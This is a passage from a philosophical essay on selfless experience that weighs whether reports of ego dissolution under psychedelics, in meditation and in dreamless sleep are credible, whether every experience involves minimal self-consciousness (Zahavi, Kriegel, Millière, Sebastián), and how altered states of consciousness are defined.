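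To explain how an experience without a self could be remembered, Millière and Newen point out that people who imagine a scene can usually remember making it up. When there is no trace of this, the brain treats the scene as a memory. This check can't depend on finding a self in the scene, because people also imagine scenes with themselves in them. People also tend to remember what happened just before and after a selfless episode, so they can easily place it in their own past.

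This is a good answer to premise 2, but it shows only that people could remember selfless experiences if they had them. It also gives a new reason to doubt the reports. If memory keeps only the gist, it may well leave out a faint sense of having a body or being somewhere. A man who remembers hearing the doorbell yesterday may remember nothing about his feet, but he would be wrong to conclude that he couldn't feel them at the time. Lin (2021) makes the same general point in *Memory and retrospective reports of totally selfless states of consciousness*, arguing that a self that is missing from the memory may have been present in the experience.

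Lin also asks what recalling an experience without a self would be like. If the person recalls it with a self in it, some philosophers would deny that this is a genuine memory, because they think memories can lose content but not gain it. If she recalls it without a self but feels that the memory is hers, her situation is the opposite of R.B.'s. This second case is close to what Millière and Newen propose. Lin accepts that it is possible but finds it as bizarre as the experience itself.

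### Fink's alternatives

The philosopher Sascha Fink doubts that memory can solve the problem. He argues that if people add a self when they recall an experience, neither they nor anyone else can tell whether the self was there from the start. He therefore asks what else the reports might describe.

As Lin explains, Fink traces the paradox to three assumptions: that each person has a single self, or a single mechanism for referring to herself; that this mechanism always produces a feeling of self; and that this feeling disappeared during the episode. If all three are true, the person could not have registered the episode as her own. If any of them is false, her report can be honest and largely accurate.

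Perhaps she had several feelings of self and lost only some of them. Perhaps her sense of self expanded until it included everything, and she described the missing boundary as a missing self. Or perhaps nobody ever has a feeling of self, and she noticed this for the first time. Fink thinks expansion is the most likely, partly because it requires only one feeling of self. This is a weak reason, because cases like those of the Geneva patients suggest that the sense of self has several partly separate forms.

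A mechanism for referring to oneself also probably doesn't have to produce a feeling. A person might register an episode as hers through a self-representation she doesn't experience, even if she had no sense of self at the time. Then there would be no paradox even if she had lost her sense of self completely.

### Testing the answers on one report

Millière and Newen quote at length from a psilocybin user's report on Erowid. Unlike most people, the writer explains what "losing my ego" meant. The writer had no memories, no body, no feeling of being located in space and no idea who they were or what a human was. There was only "now" and a dark void "that was everything and one". The self had gone "one part at a time", but the writer "did not realize this at the time". Later, memories and sensations began to appear in the void. The writer wondered whether it was a dream, then remembered having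 caused this state, "and there was a 'me' again".

Millière and Newen can easily explain how the writer knows whose experience this was, because the writer remembers both going into the void and coming out of it. But the writer did not notice the self disappearing, so the claim that it had gone may be a later judgement based on memories of the void. The writer also mentions a horror that wore off towards the end, without saying whether it felt like their own. The report is good evidence that the writer lost all sense of a body, a place and a personal history, but weaker evidence that no other form of self-consciousness remained.

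Fink's first alternative, partial loss, therefore fits the report if, for example, the horror still felt like the writer's own. Expansion of the self would explain why the void was "everything and one". Fink also suggests that people whose attention is elsewhere while the self expands will later fail to find it in its usual place and think it has gone. This matches the writer's remark that the change "really did sneak up on me". But Letheby's objection to reading Pollan this way applies here too, because the writer doesn't describe feeling like a self of any size. The idea that the writer noticed a truth about all experience fits worst, because a person who has forgotten what a human is seems unlikely to discover anything about the self. The report is consistent with either partial or total loss, and it doesn't contradict itself either way.

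### Why some people avoid saying "I"

Some people refuse to use "I" when describing part of their experience. Millière quotes a user of salvinorin A who calls the pronoun "completely inappropriate". He takes this reluctance as a sign that they had no sense of self to refer to, but he doesn't think that using "I" shows that a person had one.

In *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, Day and Zahavi reply that these people may have been perplexed about who they were. They quote a writer who uses "I (?)" and "my(?)self" when describing the height of the experience, then "I(!)" when describing the world starting to come back.

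That example supports Day and Zahavi. The writer was trying to regain control, wanted to tell the person keeping watch about feeling uneasy, and took that person to be part of "my(?)self". This sounds like someone unsure where they began and ended, but still somewhat aware of themselves. Another writer, whom Millière quotes, warns against the word "I" for a different reason: "I wasn't aware of my own existence". Perplexity doesn't explain this remark, because Day and Zahavi think awareness of existing remains.

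A person may avoid "I" when reporting an experience because she had no sense of self during it, because she didn't know who she was, or because she decided afterwards that the self is an illusion. She chooses her words once she is back to normal, so we learn less from her choice of pronoun than from her description of what was missing.

### Other sources of error

Millière and Newen argue that once the paradox is resolved, anyone who still distrusts these reports must explain what specifically is wrong with them. The reports could be flawed in several ways, not all of which would bias the evidence in the same direction.

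Drugs can cause amnesia. *Phenomenology and content of the inhaled N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience* documents partial and complete amnesia, and blackouts, in people who inhaled DMT. The cause is unknown. People may forget the experience the way they forget dreams, or it may be too strange for the brain to reconstruct. If people forget the whole peak, experiences without a self will seem rarer than they are, as Timmermann and colleagues suspect happened with the most extreme states in their study. Such experiences will seem more common than they are if people remember the light and the terror but forget a faint sense of being somewhere. Someone who was briefly unconscious may also later describe the gap as an experience of nothing.

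Many people also say they can't describe the experience. Some may resort to dramatic phrases such as "I died" or "I was nothing", which would exaggerate the loss of self. Others might say only that it was indescribable, which would give researchers no reason to count the experience as selfless. Some measures make these reports harder to interpret. According to *The clinical pharmacology and potential therapeutic applications of 5‐methoxy‐N,N‐dimethyltryptamine (5‐MeO‐DMT)*, difficulty finding words is typically one component of a mystical experience. A person may therefore score higher for mystical experience partly because she can't describe what happened.

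Teaching could bias meditators' reports in either direction. A Buddhist who has heard for years that there is no self may describe a quiet mind as selfless, which would inflate the evidence for experience without a self. A Hindu who has learned that pure awareness is her true self may describe a similar state as an experience of that self. Teaching can also change the experience itself, as suggestion may do in the rubber hand illusion, and then the report would be accurate.

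Buddhist teaching probably doesn't fully explain meditators' reports of losing the self. Lindahl and Britton (2019), in *I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here*, studied Buddhist meditators' difficulties and found six distinct changes in the sense of self, including losing the sense of agency, losing the sense of ownership and feeling differently embodied. Millière cites related interviews from 2017 in which a quarter of the meditation experiences involved losing a "basic" sense of self and 18 per cent involved losing a sense of ownership. If the meditators had only been repeating a doctrine that there is no self, we would expect their reports to be more alike. They also had little reason to invent experiences that troubled them.

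Researchers' questions can distort the evidence too. Someone who had an overwhelming experience may agree with every statement in the Ego-Dissolution Inventory. Interviewers can also bias reports in the opposite direction. One asked a sleeper a question that assumed a location.

### How to get better evidence

If a person says that her self disappeared, trained interviewers can find out what she meant by asking separately about her body, her location and her thoughts, and whether she noticed the loss at the time or worked it out later. But they can't recover what she never stored in memory, and some people still contradict themselves, as one participant did in the study by Timmermann and colleagues.

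People forget less of an experience if they are asked about it sooner, but some studies of 5-MeO-DMT have waited a long time. The drug's effects peak two to five minutes after people smoke or vaporise it, according to *A narrative synthesis of research with 5-MeO-DMT*. In *Intensity of Mystical Experiences Occasioned by 5-MeO-DMT*, 20 people at a retreat in Mexico filled in the questionnaire four to six hours after their session, which gave them plenty of time to talk about the experience and settle on a way of describing it.

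Researchers can cut the delay between a sleeper's experience and the report to seconds by waking the sleeper repeatedly during the night. Millière recommends trying this with people who often have lucid episodes without imagery. Even so, up to a third of the reports in repeated-waking studies are of "white dreams", in which people feel they were dreaming but can't say what about. They may have forgotten the dream at once or had an experience with almost nothing in it.

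Asking people about an experience while they are having it avoids the delay, but it works only when the loss of self is partial, as it was for the man who felt pulled out of the pilot's chair. Asking them about themselves might also bring their sense of self back.

Better questionnaires can separate changes that older ones mix together. *Clarifying and measuring the characteristics of experiences* (Canby, Lindahl and colleagues, 2024) identifies 16 characteristics in 386 people's accounts of losing their self or its boundaries through meditation, a psychedelic or mental illness. These include several kinds of change in the sense of self, as well as people's thoughts and feelings about what had happened. *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale* (2023), a study of 527 students, also separates losing the ego from feeling united with others. Researchers can use such scales to check whether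 a meditator and a patient who both say "I disappeared" mean the same thing.

But a questionnaire usually covers a whole episode, so it can't show whether a person lost her body, her location and her thoughts at the same time. An average over the episode can also hide a brief peak. Timmermann and colleagues found higher average scores for "oceanic boundlessness", a feeling closely related to peak experiences, at the Dutch ceremony than at the Spanish one (71 against 59 per cent of the maximum), but the interviews revealed more peak experiences in Spain.

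Measures of behaviour or brain activity don't depend on memory, but researchers still need reports to establish what those measures indicate. A general marker of selflessness may not exist. Lindström found that connectivity within the default mode network was higher in people at either end of a scale of selflessness than in people in the middle. High connectivity could therefore indicate either a strong sense of self or hardly any.

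Measuring one form of the sense of self at a time is more promising. Researchers could look for a brain signal that tracks where people feel they are, while those people are able to report it, and then look for the same signal at the peak of a drug experience. If the signal disappeared just when people later said they had been nowhere, their reports would be more credible. If it remained, they could still be right, because the brain can keep track of where a person is without her feeling that she is anywhere.

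## Is there a minimal self-consciousness that no experience can lack?

If researchers overcame the problems of memory and wording, and someone convincingly reported an experience without a body, a place, a thought or a sense of being anyone, some philosophers would still say that this person had been self-conscious. Philip Sullivan, a psychiatrist who injured his head in a car accident, described roughly this kind of experience in 1995. Coseru quotes his account of a "something" that "had no I as its subject and no content as its object". Sullivan thought "awareness" might be the nearest label, though possibly a misleading one. Coseru argues that even states like this keep a minimal subjective character, and Zahavi and Kriegel think that no experience can lack one. On their view, the something was there *for Sullivan*, which made him self-conscious in the most basic sense.

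### Awareness of oneself or of one's experience

A woman who hears a tap dripping might be aware of herself as the person hearing it, or only of the hearing. Following the phenomenologist Aron Gurwitsch, philosophers call awareness of a self *egological* self-consciousness and awareness of the experience itself *non-egological* self-consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* gives the usual definition of self-consciousness as awareness of oneself as oneself, which is egological. Millière's six forms of self-consciousness are also egological. Guillot's for-me-ness is awareness of the experience itself, so it is non-egological.

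Most philosophers who find self-consciousness in all experience mean the non-egological kind. Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, used *conscience de soi* ("self-consciousness") to mean consciousness of consciousness. Some work, such as *What Is Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness an Awareness Of?*, argues for the egological view instead. But the non-egological claim is easier to defend for every experience, since it doesn't require a newborn with a stomach ache to be aware of herself.

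Phenomenologists' wording often suggests something stronger than for-me-ness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, they hold that experience is "implicitly marked as my experience". Taken literally, this is mineness, which people with depersonalization seem to lose. Zahavi and Kriegel are more likely to be right about every experience if they claim only for-me-ness.

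### Can someone be unaware of her own experience?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that nobody can consciously see or hear a thing while wholly unaware of seeing or hearing it. An experience with "no awareness whatever of its occurrence", he wrote, would be an unconscious one. Kriegel similarly holds that nobody can consciously think or experience something without being at least peripherally aware of doing so. We can set out the argument as follows:

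1. If a person is in no way aware of a mental state, that state is not conscious.
2. So a person is in some way aware of each of her conscious experiences.
3. Being aware of one's own experience is a form of self-consciousness.
4. So every conscious experience involves self-consciousness.

The argument depends mainly on premise 1. In *Constitutive Self-Consciousness*, Millière (2025) distinguishes two readings of such claims. On the deflationary reading, a woman is aware of her headache simply because it contributes to what it is like to be her at that moment. Premise 1 is then true, but it says only that a state which contributes nothing to experience is not conscious. On the inflationary reading, she feels the throbbing and is also aware of feeling it, and this awareness makes its own contribution to what the experience is like. Premise 1 then needs further support, because a headache might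 hurt without this additional awareness.

The two readings are easy to confuse. According to Nagel's formula, there is something an experience is like *for* the person who has it. The word "for" doesn't always imply awareness. A drought is bad for a tree, though the tree is aware of nothing. A headache is like something for a woman because it affects how she feels, and it doesn't follow that she has a second awareness directed at the headache. This is an objection to what the philosopher Daniel Stoljar calls the "emphatic argument", which Millière discusses in his doctoral thesis. The argument is that the word "for", when stressed, implies that the person is aware of her experience, or represents it.

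Even theories that require this second awareness may not make it part of what the headache feels like. Rosenthal, for example, holds that higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious, so he could accept premise 1 but deny that people feel any awareness of their own experience.

### Kriegel's inner awareness

Kriegel accepts the inflationary reading. He distinguishes outer awareness, such as seeing a blue sky, from inner awareness of the seeing, and he thinks inner awareness is part of how every experience feels. He compares it to the keystone of an arch, which is one of the stones but also keeps the arch from collapsing. Inner awareness would likewise be one element of an experience and also the element that makes the rest conscious.

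Millière objects that Kriegel counts the same thing twice. Every coloured object has some colour, but having some colour is not an extra colour that a red ball has besides red. Similarly, every experience feels some way, but feeling some way is not an extra feeling that comes with the smell of honeysuckle. There could be a background awareness in all experience, and Metzinger has suggested something like it. But this would be a substantial discovery about experience, and Nagel's formula doesn't imply it.

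Kriegel's main evidence is introspection. He finds inner awareness so evident that he can't imagine an experience without it, but many other philosophers say they find no such awareness in their own experience. Kriegel replies that inner awareness is normally in the background, and that introspecting brings it into the foreground and so "annihilates" it in its usual state. This would explain why sceptics don't find it. But it also means that Kriegel can't have observed it in its usual state by introspecting, so he needs some other reason for his confidence.

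Kriegel's account is also hard to reconcile with transparency, which he says he accepts. Transparency is the claim that people who attend to their experience of the sky, for example, find only the sky. Millière argues that if introspection makes inner awareness the focus of attention, a person who introspects should find something besides the sky. Other philosophers who believe in inner awareness avoid the problem by rejecting transparency.

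Some defenders appeal to memory instead. They argue that a person can remember an event only if she was aware of it, and that since she can remember her experiences, she must have been aware of those too. Millière replies with the example of the dissonant chord near the beginning of Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde*. Remembering the chord as one heard it seems to be the same as remembering the experience of hearing it. To have either memory, a person must have heard the chord consciously, but she need not have been separately aware of hearing it.

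A similar argument starts from attention. A person can attend to any of her conscious experiences, and she can attend only to what she is aware of, so she must be aware of them all. But perhaps she becomes aware of an experience only when she attends to it. Sá Pereira discusses a well-known version of this objection, which compares self-consciousness to the light in a refrigerator. The light is on whenever someone opens the door, so a careless observer might conclude that it is always on.

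Zahavi answers that the comparison wrongly treats experience as an object that someone looks at. Sá Pereira objects that this answer assumes what is in dispute. Zahavi's answer is fair if for-me-ness is only the experience's being conscious, because nobody has to check that a conscious headache is conscious when the person who has it isn't thinking about it. The answer doesn't help Kriegel, who takes for-me-ness to be something more and so needs a reason to think it is there when nobody is attending to it.

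### Mick and Mack

Zahavi's own argument begins with a comparison between people. He imagines twins, Mick and Mack, who are physically and psychologically alike in every detail and have experiences that feel exactly the same. An outside observer would find no difference in quality between their experiences. But for Mick there is a crucial difference, because he lives through only one of them. The argument runs roughly like this:

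1. Mick's and Mack's experiences feel exactly alike, but only Mick's is present to Mick.
2. This isn't merely a matter of which twin has which experience. If they both weigh 80 kilograms, each has his own weight, but there is nothing it is like for Mick to weigh 80 kilograms.
3. So Mick's experience has a first-personal character, since it is present to him in a way that it is to nobody else.
4. Everyone's experiences have this character, and it is a minimal form of self-consciousness.
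5. So every experience involves a minimal form of self-consciousness.

Premises 1 and 2 are plausible. The important step infers that the experience has a special character from the fact that only Mick has it. In his thesis, Millière imagines a device like the portal in the film *Being John Malkovich*, through which a visitor could enter either twin's stream of consciousness. She could not tell which twin's experience she was having, and she would notice no change even if she switched rapidly between them. So Mick's experience has no felt quality that marks it as his.

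Zahavi says that for-me-ness is not an extra ingredient of experience, so his conclusion must be the more modest one that each experience contributes to what it is like to be one person and nobody else. Millière thinks this is true, and that it already follows from what we mean by a conscious experience.

Letheby questions the same step in the argument. He accepts that Pollan is better placed than anyone else to report on his own drug experience, but thinks this may be a fact about what Pollan can know rather than about how the experience felt. Similarly, someone looking through a keyhole may be the only person who can see into a room, but nothing in the room shows that she is the one seeing it.

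In *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, Day and Zahavi answer that if Pollan's experience was not present to him in a first-personal way, it was either not present to him at all or present in the way other people's experiences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that anyone who denies for-me-ness would have to be blind to her own mind or know it just as she knows the minds of others. Neither option is believable. A woman who says she has a headache relies on different evidence than when she says her husband has one.

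But Letheby could say that Pollan's terror was present to him simply because he was terrified, and that this required no further felt feature. Day and Zahavi can hardly object, since they don't believe in a further feature either. Letheby's main difficulty comes from his own view that nearly all experiences have for-me-ness as part of how they feel and that a few drug experiences lack it. He has to say what those few are missing. If they lack only a felt mark of belonging to the person, then, as Day and Zahavi say, he is talking about mineness. If they are not present to anyone, it is hard to see how they could be experiences.

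### Awareness of oneself as a point of view

Sebastián (2020), in *Perspectival self-consciousness and ego-dissolution*, defends an intermediate position. Unlike most universalists, he thinks the minimal form of self-consciousness concerns the person and not just her experience. But he denies that she has to be aware of herself as an object, the way she is aware of a mug on the table.

Sebastián explains the difference with a mirror. A man looks into it and thinks "I am wearing a sweater". He could be wrong because the person in the mirror is somebody else. If he thinks "I see a sweater", he could also be wrong, because it might be a cardigan or a hallucination. But he can't have mistaken another person for himself, because he didn't have to work out which person he was. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Sebastián thinks that in every ordinary experience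 we attribute a state to ourselves in this way, without identifying ourselves as anyone in particular and without using concepts. He calls this perspectival first-person awareness.

Minimal self-consciousness resembles the "here" in visual experience. Someone standing in the main square of Mexico City sees the palace to the right of the cathedral. Her position affects how things look, but it isn't one of the things she sees. Sebastián thinks Hume failed to find a self for the same reason. A person is aware of herself as the one for whom things appear, so she won't find herself among them.

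This awareness could survive most of what people report losing. It doesn't include a body, a history, a boundary or any control over one's thoughts. Sebastián thinks it doesn't even require a location, since someone can wonder whether Madrid is the capital of Spain without anything spatial in her experience. He applies the idea to dreamless sleep, where a sleeper's experience of nothingness might represent only that there is nothing, or it might represent that she herself is in an empty state. In the second case she would still have perspectival awareness, and it would be easy to explain why she says on waking that she slept peacefully.

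Sebastián reads meditators' reports in the same way. One meditator told Dor-Ziderman and colleagues that an experience "had no address", then said, "It was not 100%", and that there was no sense of "an object there running the show". Sebastián concludes that the meditator had lost awareness of the self as an object, which is compatible with keeping a first-person perspective.

He claims only that such reports don't rule out perspectival awareness, and he shows this. But he assumes that ordinary experience includes it, and the comparison with "here" suggests a reason to doubt that. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees is correct only if it is 20 degrees where the thermometer is. The reading's accuracy depends on a place, but the reading doesn't represent that place. Similarly, the accuracy of a woman's experience of a mug may depend on whether the mug is in front of *her*, without her being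 aware of herself at all. If so, perspectival awareness might be missing from ordinary experience as well as from the meditator's.

### How much of this is about words?

Millière has consistently denied that every experience includes consciousness of *oneself*. *The varieties of selflessness* (2020) rejects the view that consciousness requires self-consciousness, and argues that some drug experiences are totally selfless even if they keep for-me-ness. In 2025 he made explicit that for-me-ness, in the thin sense, comes with consciousness, writing that a mental state is conscious if and only if it has for-me-ness. He had already accepted this deflationary reading in his 2019 thesis, so the 2025 claim is less of a concession to Zahavi than it seems.

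Millière still doesn't want to call it self-consciousness. Philosophers who do have to add that they mean a "minimal" or "pre-reflective" kind, which involves no reflection and no awareness of a self as an object, and readers misunderstand them anyway. He thinks it would be simpler to drop the term.

Day and Zahavi reply that the broader use is well established in both Western and Indian philosophy, and that a few recent misunderstandings are no reason to abandon it. They think it would be more misleading to call an experience selfless when it is subjective and present to someone. They conclude that much of the dispute is verbal and depends on how thin a notion of self each side uses.

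This is right about Zahavi and Millière, at least on for-me-ness. Both terms have disadvantages. Sullivan would probably be surprised to learn that he had been self-conscious, while a reader told that his experience was totally selfless might think it happened to nobody. It is safer to say that an experience had for-me-ness and then list which forms of consciousness of oneself were present.

Matthew MacKenzie, a scholar of Buddhist philosophy, draws a similar line between subjectivity and selfhood. As Day and Zahavi explain, he builds on Dignāga and Dharmakīrti, who held that an experience presents both its object and itself. Dharmakīrti compared awareness to a light, which illuminates itself as well as other things. MacKenzie concludes that every experience has a minimal subjectivity. But he thinks a self also requires ownership, agency and valuing things, so an experience can be subjective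 without any sense of self. A Buddhist can therefore accept something very like Zahavi's for-me-ness and still deny that it reveals a self.

Day and Zahavi object that MacKenzie describes minimal subjectivity as including a first-person perspective and a contrast between self and other. They ask why that isn't enough for a minimal sense of self. If MacKenzie does require the contrast, their objection is good, and it is also harder to defend his claim that every experience has minimal subjectivity, since people who describe non-dual awareness say this contrast disappears. If he requires only that an experience presents itself, as a light does, he avoids both problems.

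Day and Zahavi face a similar choice. Their argument that no experience can lack for-me-ness is about awareness of experience. But they describe the people with the most extreme losses on 5-MeO-DMT as having a "bare consciousness of one's existence" and being unable to work out who they were. Someone who is aware that she exists is aware of *herself*. This doesn't follow from her experience being present to her, because she might have been aware only of a white light. On this point, Day and Zahavi disagree with Millière about what the experience was like, not just what to call it.

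### Could any evidence count against it?

Zahavi treats absorbed activity as a case in which self-consciousness persists without reflection. Sá Pereira uses it to repeat his complaint about depersonalization, that no evidence could count against the universalist claim. Musicians, athletes and climbers sometimes say of their most absorbed moments that "it was as if I wasn't there anymore, only the playing remained". A universalist can reply that the playing was still there for the musician, and could say the same about any other report of self-loss. Sá Pereira asks only that some possible evidence should count against the claim, not that a single observation should be able to refute it.

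He admits that the reports don't refute Zahavi's claim but thinks that brain research counts indirectly against it. During deep absorption, activity falls in parts of the default mode network linked to thinking about oneself, while regions that guide movement stay active. This is good evidence that an absorbed pianist isn't reflecting on herself, but Zahavi never said that she was, so it doesn't affect his claim.

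Day and Zahavi hold that for-me-ness belongs to all conscious states *a priori*, meaning that we can know this without observing particular cases. They acknowledge that no report could refute this claim, and they consider it misguided to look for exceptions. If for-me-ness is just an experience's being present to the person who has it, they are right, because the definition rules out an experience without for-me-ness, whatever drug users report.

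A claim about what "experience" means can be sound even if reports can't count against it. But then reports can't support it either, so the 411 drug reports are not evidence that for-me-ness remained, although Day and Zahavi present them as revealing minimal self-consciousness in a pure form. The remaining empirical question is whether people can lose richer forms of self-consciousness, including a bare awareness that they exist.

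Sebastián points out that universalism could be refuted if it rested on observing that ordinary experiences have a first-person perspective. A universalist who wants to make a refutable claim like this would first have to say what minimal self-consciousness adds to an experience beyond its being conscious. She would also have to say, before looking at the reports, how a person who lacked it would differ from one who had it but didn't notice or remember it.

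Sebastián's own view could meet these conditions. If people always attribute their experiences to themselves directly, nobody should have to work out afterwards whose experience it was. The report of the sleeper for whom a tapping "felt itself", and who only later took the experience to be their own, would be some evidence against this. One such report could easily result from faulty memory, but several similar ones from people questioned within seconds of being woken would be harder to explain away.

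Day and Zahavi's claim about a bare awareness of existing can be tested in a similar way. They could predict that people who lose the sense of their body and location, and stop having thoughts, will still recall having been aware of existing, if an interviewer asks soon enough and without suggesting an answer. If many people clearly remembered a light or a sound but said, as Sullivan did, that there had been no "I", Day and Zahavi would then have to count that as evidence against their claim.

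Kriegel would find it harder to make such a prediction. On his view, all experience stops when inner awareness does, so nobody could notice that it had gone. In this respect it differs from a refrigerator's hum, which people often notice only when it stops. He could test his view only if inner awareness varied in strength. He would then have to say what a weaker inner awareness changes, such as how well people remember an experience, and how researchers could measure inner awareness without assuming that good memory is a sign of it.

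## Is a change in the sense of self a change in consciousness?

Even if every experience contains a minimal self-consciousness, richer forms of it can change or disappear while a person goes on experiencing things. Psychologists often call such episodes altered states of consciousness. That could mean that someone who seems to float near the ceiling is less conscious than usual, or more, or only that she is having an odd experience. "A change in consciousness" can mean at least five things:

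- A change in content is a change in what a person experiences. The kettle stops whistling and she hears the rain instead.
- A change in global state is a change in her overall condition, as when she falls asleep and starts to dream.
- A loss of experience means that, for a while, there is nothing it is like to be her.
- An unfelt change in self-representation alters the information her brain holds about her, but not how anything feels.
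- A change in belief or report alters only what she thinks or says. She might read Hume on the train and decide that she has no self, while her experience of the journey stays just as it was.

Some of these changes can happen together. When someone falls into dreamless sleep, their global state changes and, on the usual view, they also stop having experiences.

### Felt and unfelt changes

The sense of self is part of what an experience is like, so when it changes, the content of experience changes too. Feeling that they were at the ceiling did not make the person less conscious, just as climbing a ladder changes how someone sees the room but not how conscious they are.

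A person's self-representation can change without any change in what she experiences. If a participant in the rubber hand illusion points two centimetres away from her hidden hand, her brain has presumably shifted its estimate of where the hand is, but that doesn't show that she feels it there.

Sweating when the experimenter threatens the rubber hand isn't enough to show that a person's experience has changed either. People also sweat when a knife approaches an actor's hand in a film, without feeling that the hand is their own. Researchers can use such measures as signs of a changed experience only if the measures agree with what people report, and pointing agrees only weakly with those reports.

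### What makes a state altered?

A change in content can't be enough for a new global state, because then even hearing a doorbell would produce one. The psychologist G. W. Farthing required a temporary change in the overall pattern of experience and the person's belief that their mind was working unusually. Revonsuo, Kallio and Sikka (2009), in *What is an altered state of consciousness?*, object that the person's belief is a poor guide to whether their state has changed. Dreamers rarely realise that they are dreaming, while someone who witnesses a catastrophe such as the 9/11 attacks may think they are having a nightmare. An unusual pattern of experience is also a poor guide, since people can dream about ordinary things and see extraordinary things while awake.

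Revonsuo and colleagues look instead at the unconscious mechanisms that produce experience, which they compare with a digital camera. Normally the picture on the camera's screen matches the scene. If the electronics distort the signal, the picture will be wrong, but nobody can tell from the picture alone. Revonsuo and colleagues hold that a person is in an altered state when the background mechanisms of her consciousness temporarily tend to misrepresent the world or herself.

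A state counts as altered only if this tendency toward error is general. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid hallucinations, but these are only visual and fairly predictable in content, so Revonsuo and colleagues say they are in a normal state. Dreams, psychotic episodes and psychedelic experiences count as altered states because the errors can affect perception, memory and belief. Deep sleep without any experience counts as "nonconscious" rather than altered.

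This definition is harder to apply to the loss of the sense of self. If Letheby and Gerrans are right that the self-model represents something that doesn't exist, then people misrepresent themselves in ordinary waking life, and a person who loses the self-model has stopped making that mistake.

Revonsuo and colleagues can avoid this problem in most drug cases because they also count failing to experience something that is there as misrepresentation. Someone on 5-MeO-DMT who feels no body and no location still has both, whether or not she has a self in any further sense. Their definition applies less clearly to a meditator who hears a bell and knows where she is sitting but doesn't feel separate from the sound.

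Cardeña, Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Taxonomy of Altered (Nonordinary) States of Consciousness*, classify altered states mainly by how they feel, so they don't have to decide which experiences are accurate. They agree with Revonsuo's group that an altered state is more than a change in content and that a person can be in one without noticing. The sixteen specialists revised their drafts until they agreed on eight kinds of state, so the scheme reflects expert opinion rather than an analysis of data.

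One classification of experiences groups out-of-body experiences and depersonalization under "experiential detachment", in which people feel detached from their bodies, their feelings or the world but usually keep their sense of identity. It has separate categories for altered identity, as when someone in a possession ritual seems to become another person, and for experiences of unity. One example of unity is the writer Arthur Koestler, who thought he might be shot and recalled floating on a river of peace until "there was no river and no I". The classification avoids the term "ego dissolution" as too vague.

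### More conscious, or differently conscious?

Doctors commonly rank patients with brain injuries on a single scale of consciousness. They place patients in a vegetative state below those who are minimally conscious, and minimally conscious patients below those emerging from that state (*Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness*, 2019).

*Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses of ketamine* (Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar scale based on how varied the brain's signals are. Wakeful rest and dreaming sleep had ranked highest, and coma and general anaesthesia lowest. Ketamine, LSD and psilocybin made the signals more varied than they are in wakeful rest. If this variety measures how conscious someone is, people may become more conscious on these drugs even as they lose their sense of self.

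In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that global states of consciousness don't form a single scale of levels. To be conscious is to have some experience. "You're always either conscious or not conscious," Hohwy says in Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness*, and the other differences are in what someone is conscious of and what she does with it. Global states also differ in several respects at once, so a person may gain in one respect and lose in another.

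In *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, Bayne and Carter (2018) apply this argument to psychedelics. They think it is wrong to call psychedelic states "higher", because the drugs affect different aspects of consciousness in very different ways and seriously impair some of the capacities associated with it. The person on 5-MeO-DMT who felt infinite bliss but could not see, hear or think is an extreme example. It would be arbitrary to decide whether the bliss outweighed the losses.

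The 2019 paper on treatment accepts much of this criticism, but defends simple scales as useful in practice and points out that the proposed dimensions are still rather vague. That usefulness doesn't show that the scales measure degrees of consciousness, though. A thermometer helps a nurse find out who is ill, but she wouldn't rank her patients' health by their temperature. Signal variety might likewise help doctors tell *whether* a silent patient is conscious without measuring *how* conscious she is. On both views, a person can lose her sense of self on LSD or psilocybin without becoming less conscious.

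If global states aren't levels, we need another way to tell a change of state from a change in content. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* (2024) describes McKilliam's proposal that a global state is the set of conscious capacities available at the time, such as the capacity to see colours. A woman solving an equation may not be thinking about herself, but she could if someone called her name, so only the content of her experience has changed. Someone at the peak of a 5-MeO-DMT experience probably couldn't think about herself whatever anyone said to her, so her global state has changed too.

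### Can someone be more or less self-conscious?

Even if consciousness has no levels, the sense of self might have them, ranging from a bare feeling of being somewhere to reflection on one's whole life. Millière, in *Are there degrees of self-consciousness?*, rejects several versions of this idea. One version is that people are more self-conscious when their awareness of themselves is more vivid. But any experience might be vivid, whether or not it is about oneself, and it is hard to say whether "I am a human being" is a more vivid thought than "I live on planet Earth".

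Millière thinks the most interesting version compares self-consciousness to scaffolding, in which each level depends on the one below. If the lowest level were a sense of location, nobody could feel their body or think about themselves without also feeling that they were somewhere. If it were instead a sense of the body, nobody could feel located without feeling a body.

Evidence from DMT counts against the view that awareness of the body is the most basic part of the sense of self. In one study, almost all the participants said in interviews that they had lost awareness of their bodies for several minutes, apparently including their heartbeat and breathing. Yet people on the drug could still say where they were in the scenes they hallucinated.

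Millière interviewed a woman in writing to find out whether people can feel their bodies without feeling located. The woman, whom he calls MVS, was born deaf and later lost nearly all her sight. When she takes out her cochlear implants and relaxes in the bath, "slowly the whole world vanishes" and she loses all sense of where she is, but she said she was still aware of her body and limbs.

Someone could still hold that thinking about oneself requires *either* a sense of the body or a sense of location. Millière's evidence against this is weaker. When he asked MVS for more detail, she said she felt her body only for a split second at a time, when part of it twitched. She remained aware "to some degree" of what was happening to her, and he sees no reason why she couldn't have thought about herself between twitches, but she didn't say that she had.

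He also mentions drug users who thought about their own deaths after losing awareness of their bodies and surroundings, though one of them felt "suspended in space", which sounds like a sense of being somewhere. These cases make it doubtful that thinking about oneself needs a bodily or spatial foundation, but they don't rule out that it does.

We could also count the forms of self-consciousness a person has, and say that someone with three is more self-conscious than someone with two. Millière finds this arbitrary. A man who sees and touches an apple isn't more conscious of the apple than a man who only sees it. Similarly, a woman who feels no body during an out-of-body experience, but knows where she seems to be and thinks about herself, isn't less self-conscious than usual.

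Millière prefers to treat each form as a separate dimension. Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, had already proposed a simplified model with two dimensions, roughly for the bodily self and the narrative self. Drugs and meditation can disrupt either to varying degrees. Someone's sense of location may therefore be faint or strong, even though self-consciousness has no overall level that could rise or fall.

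### Five cases

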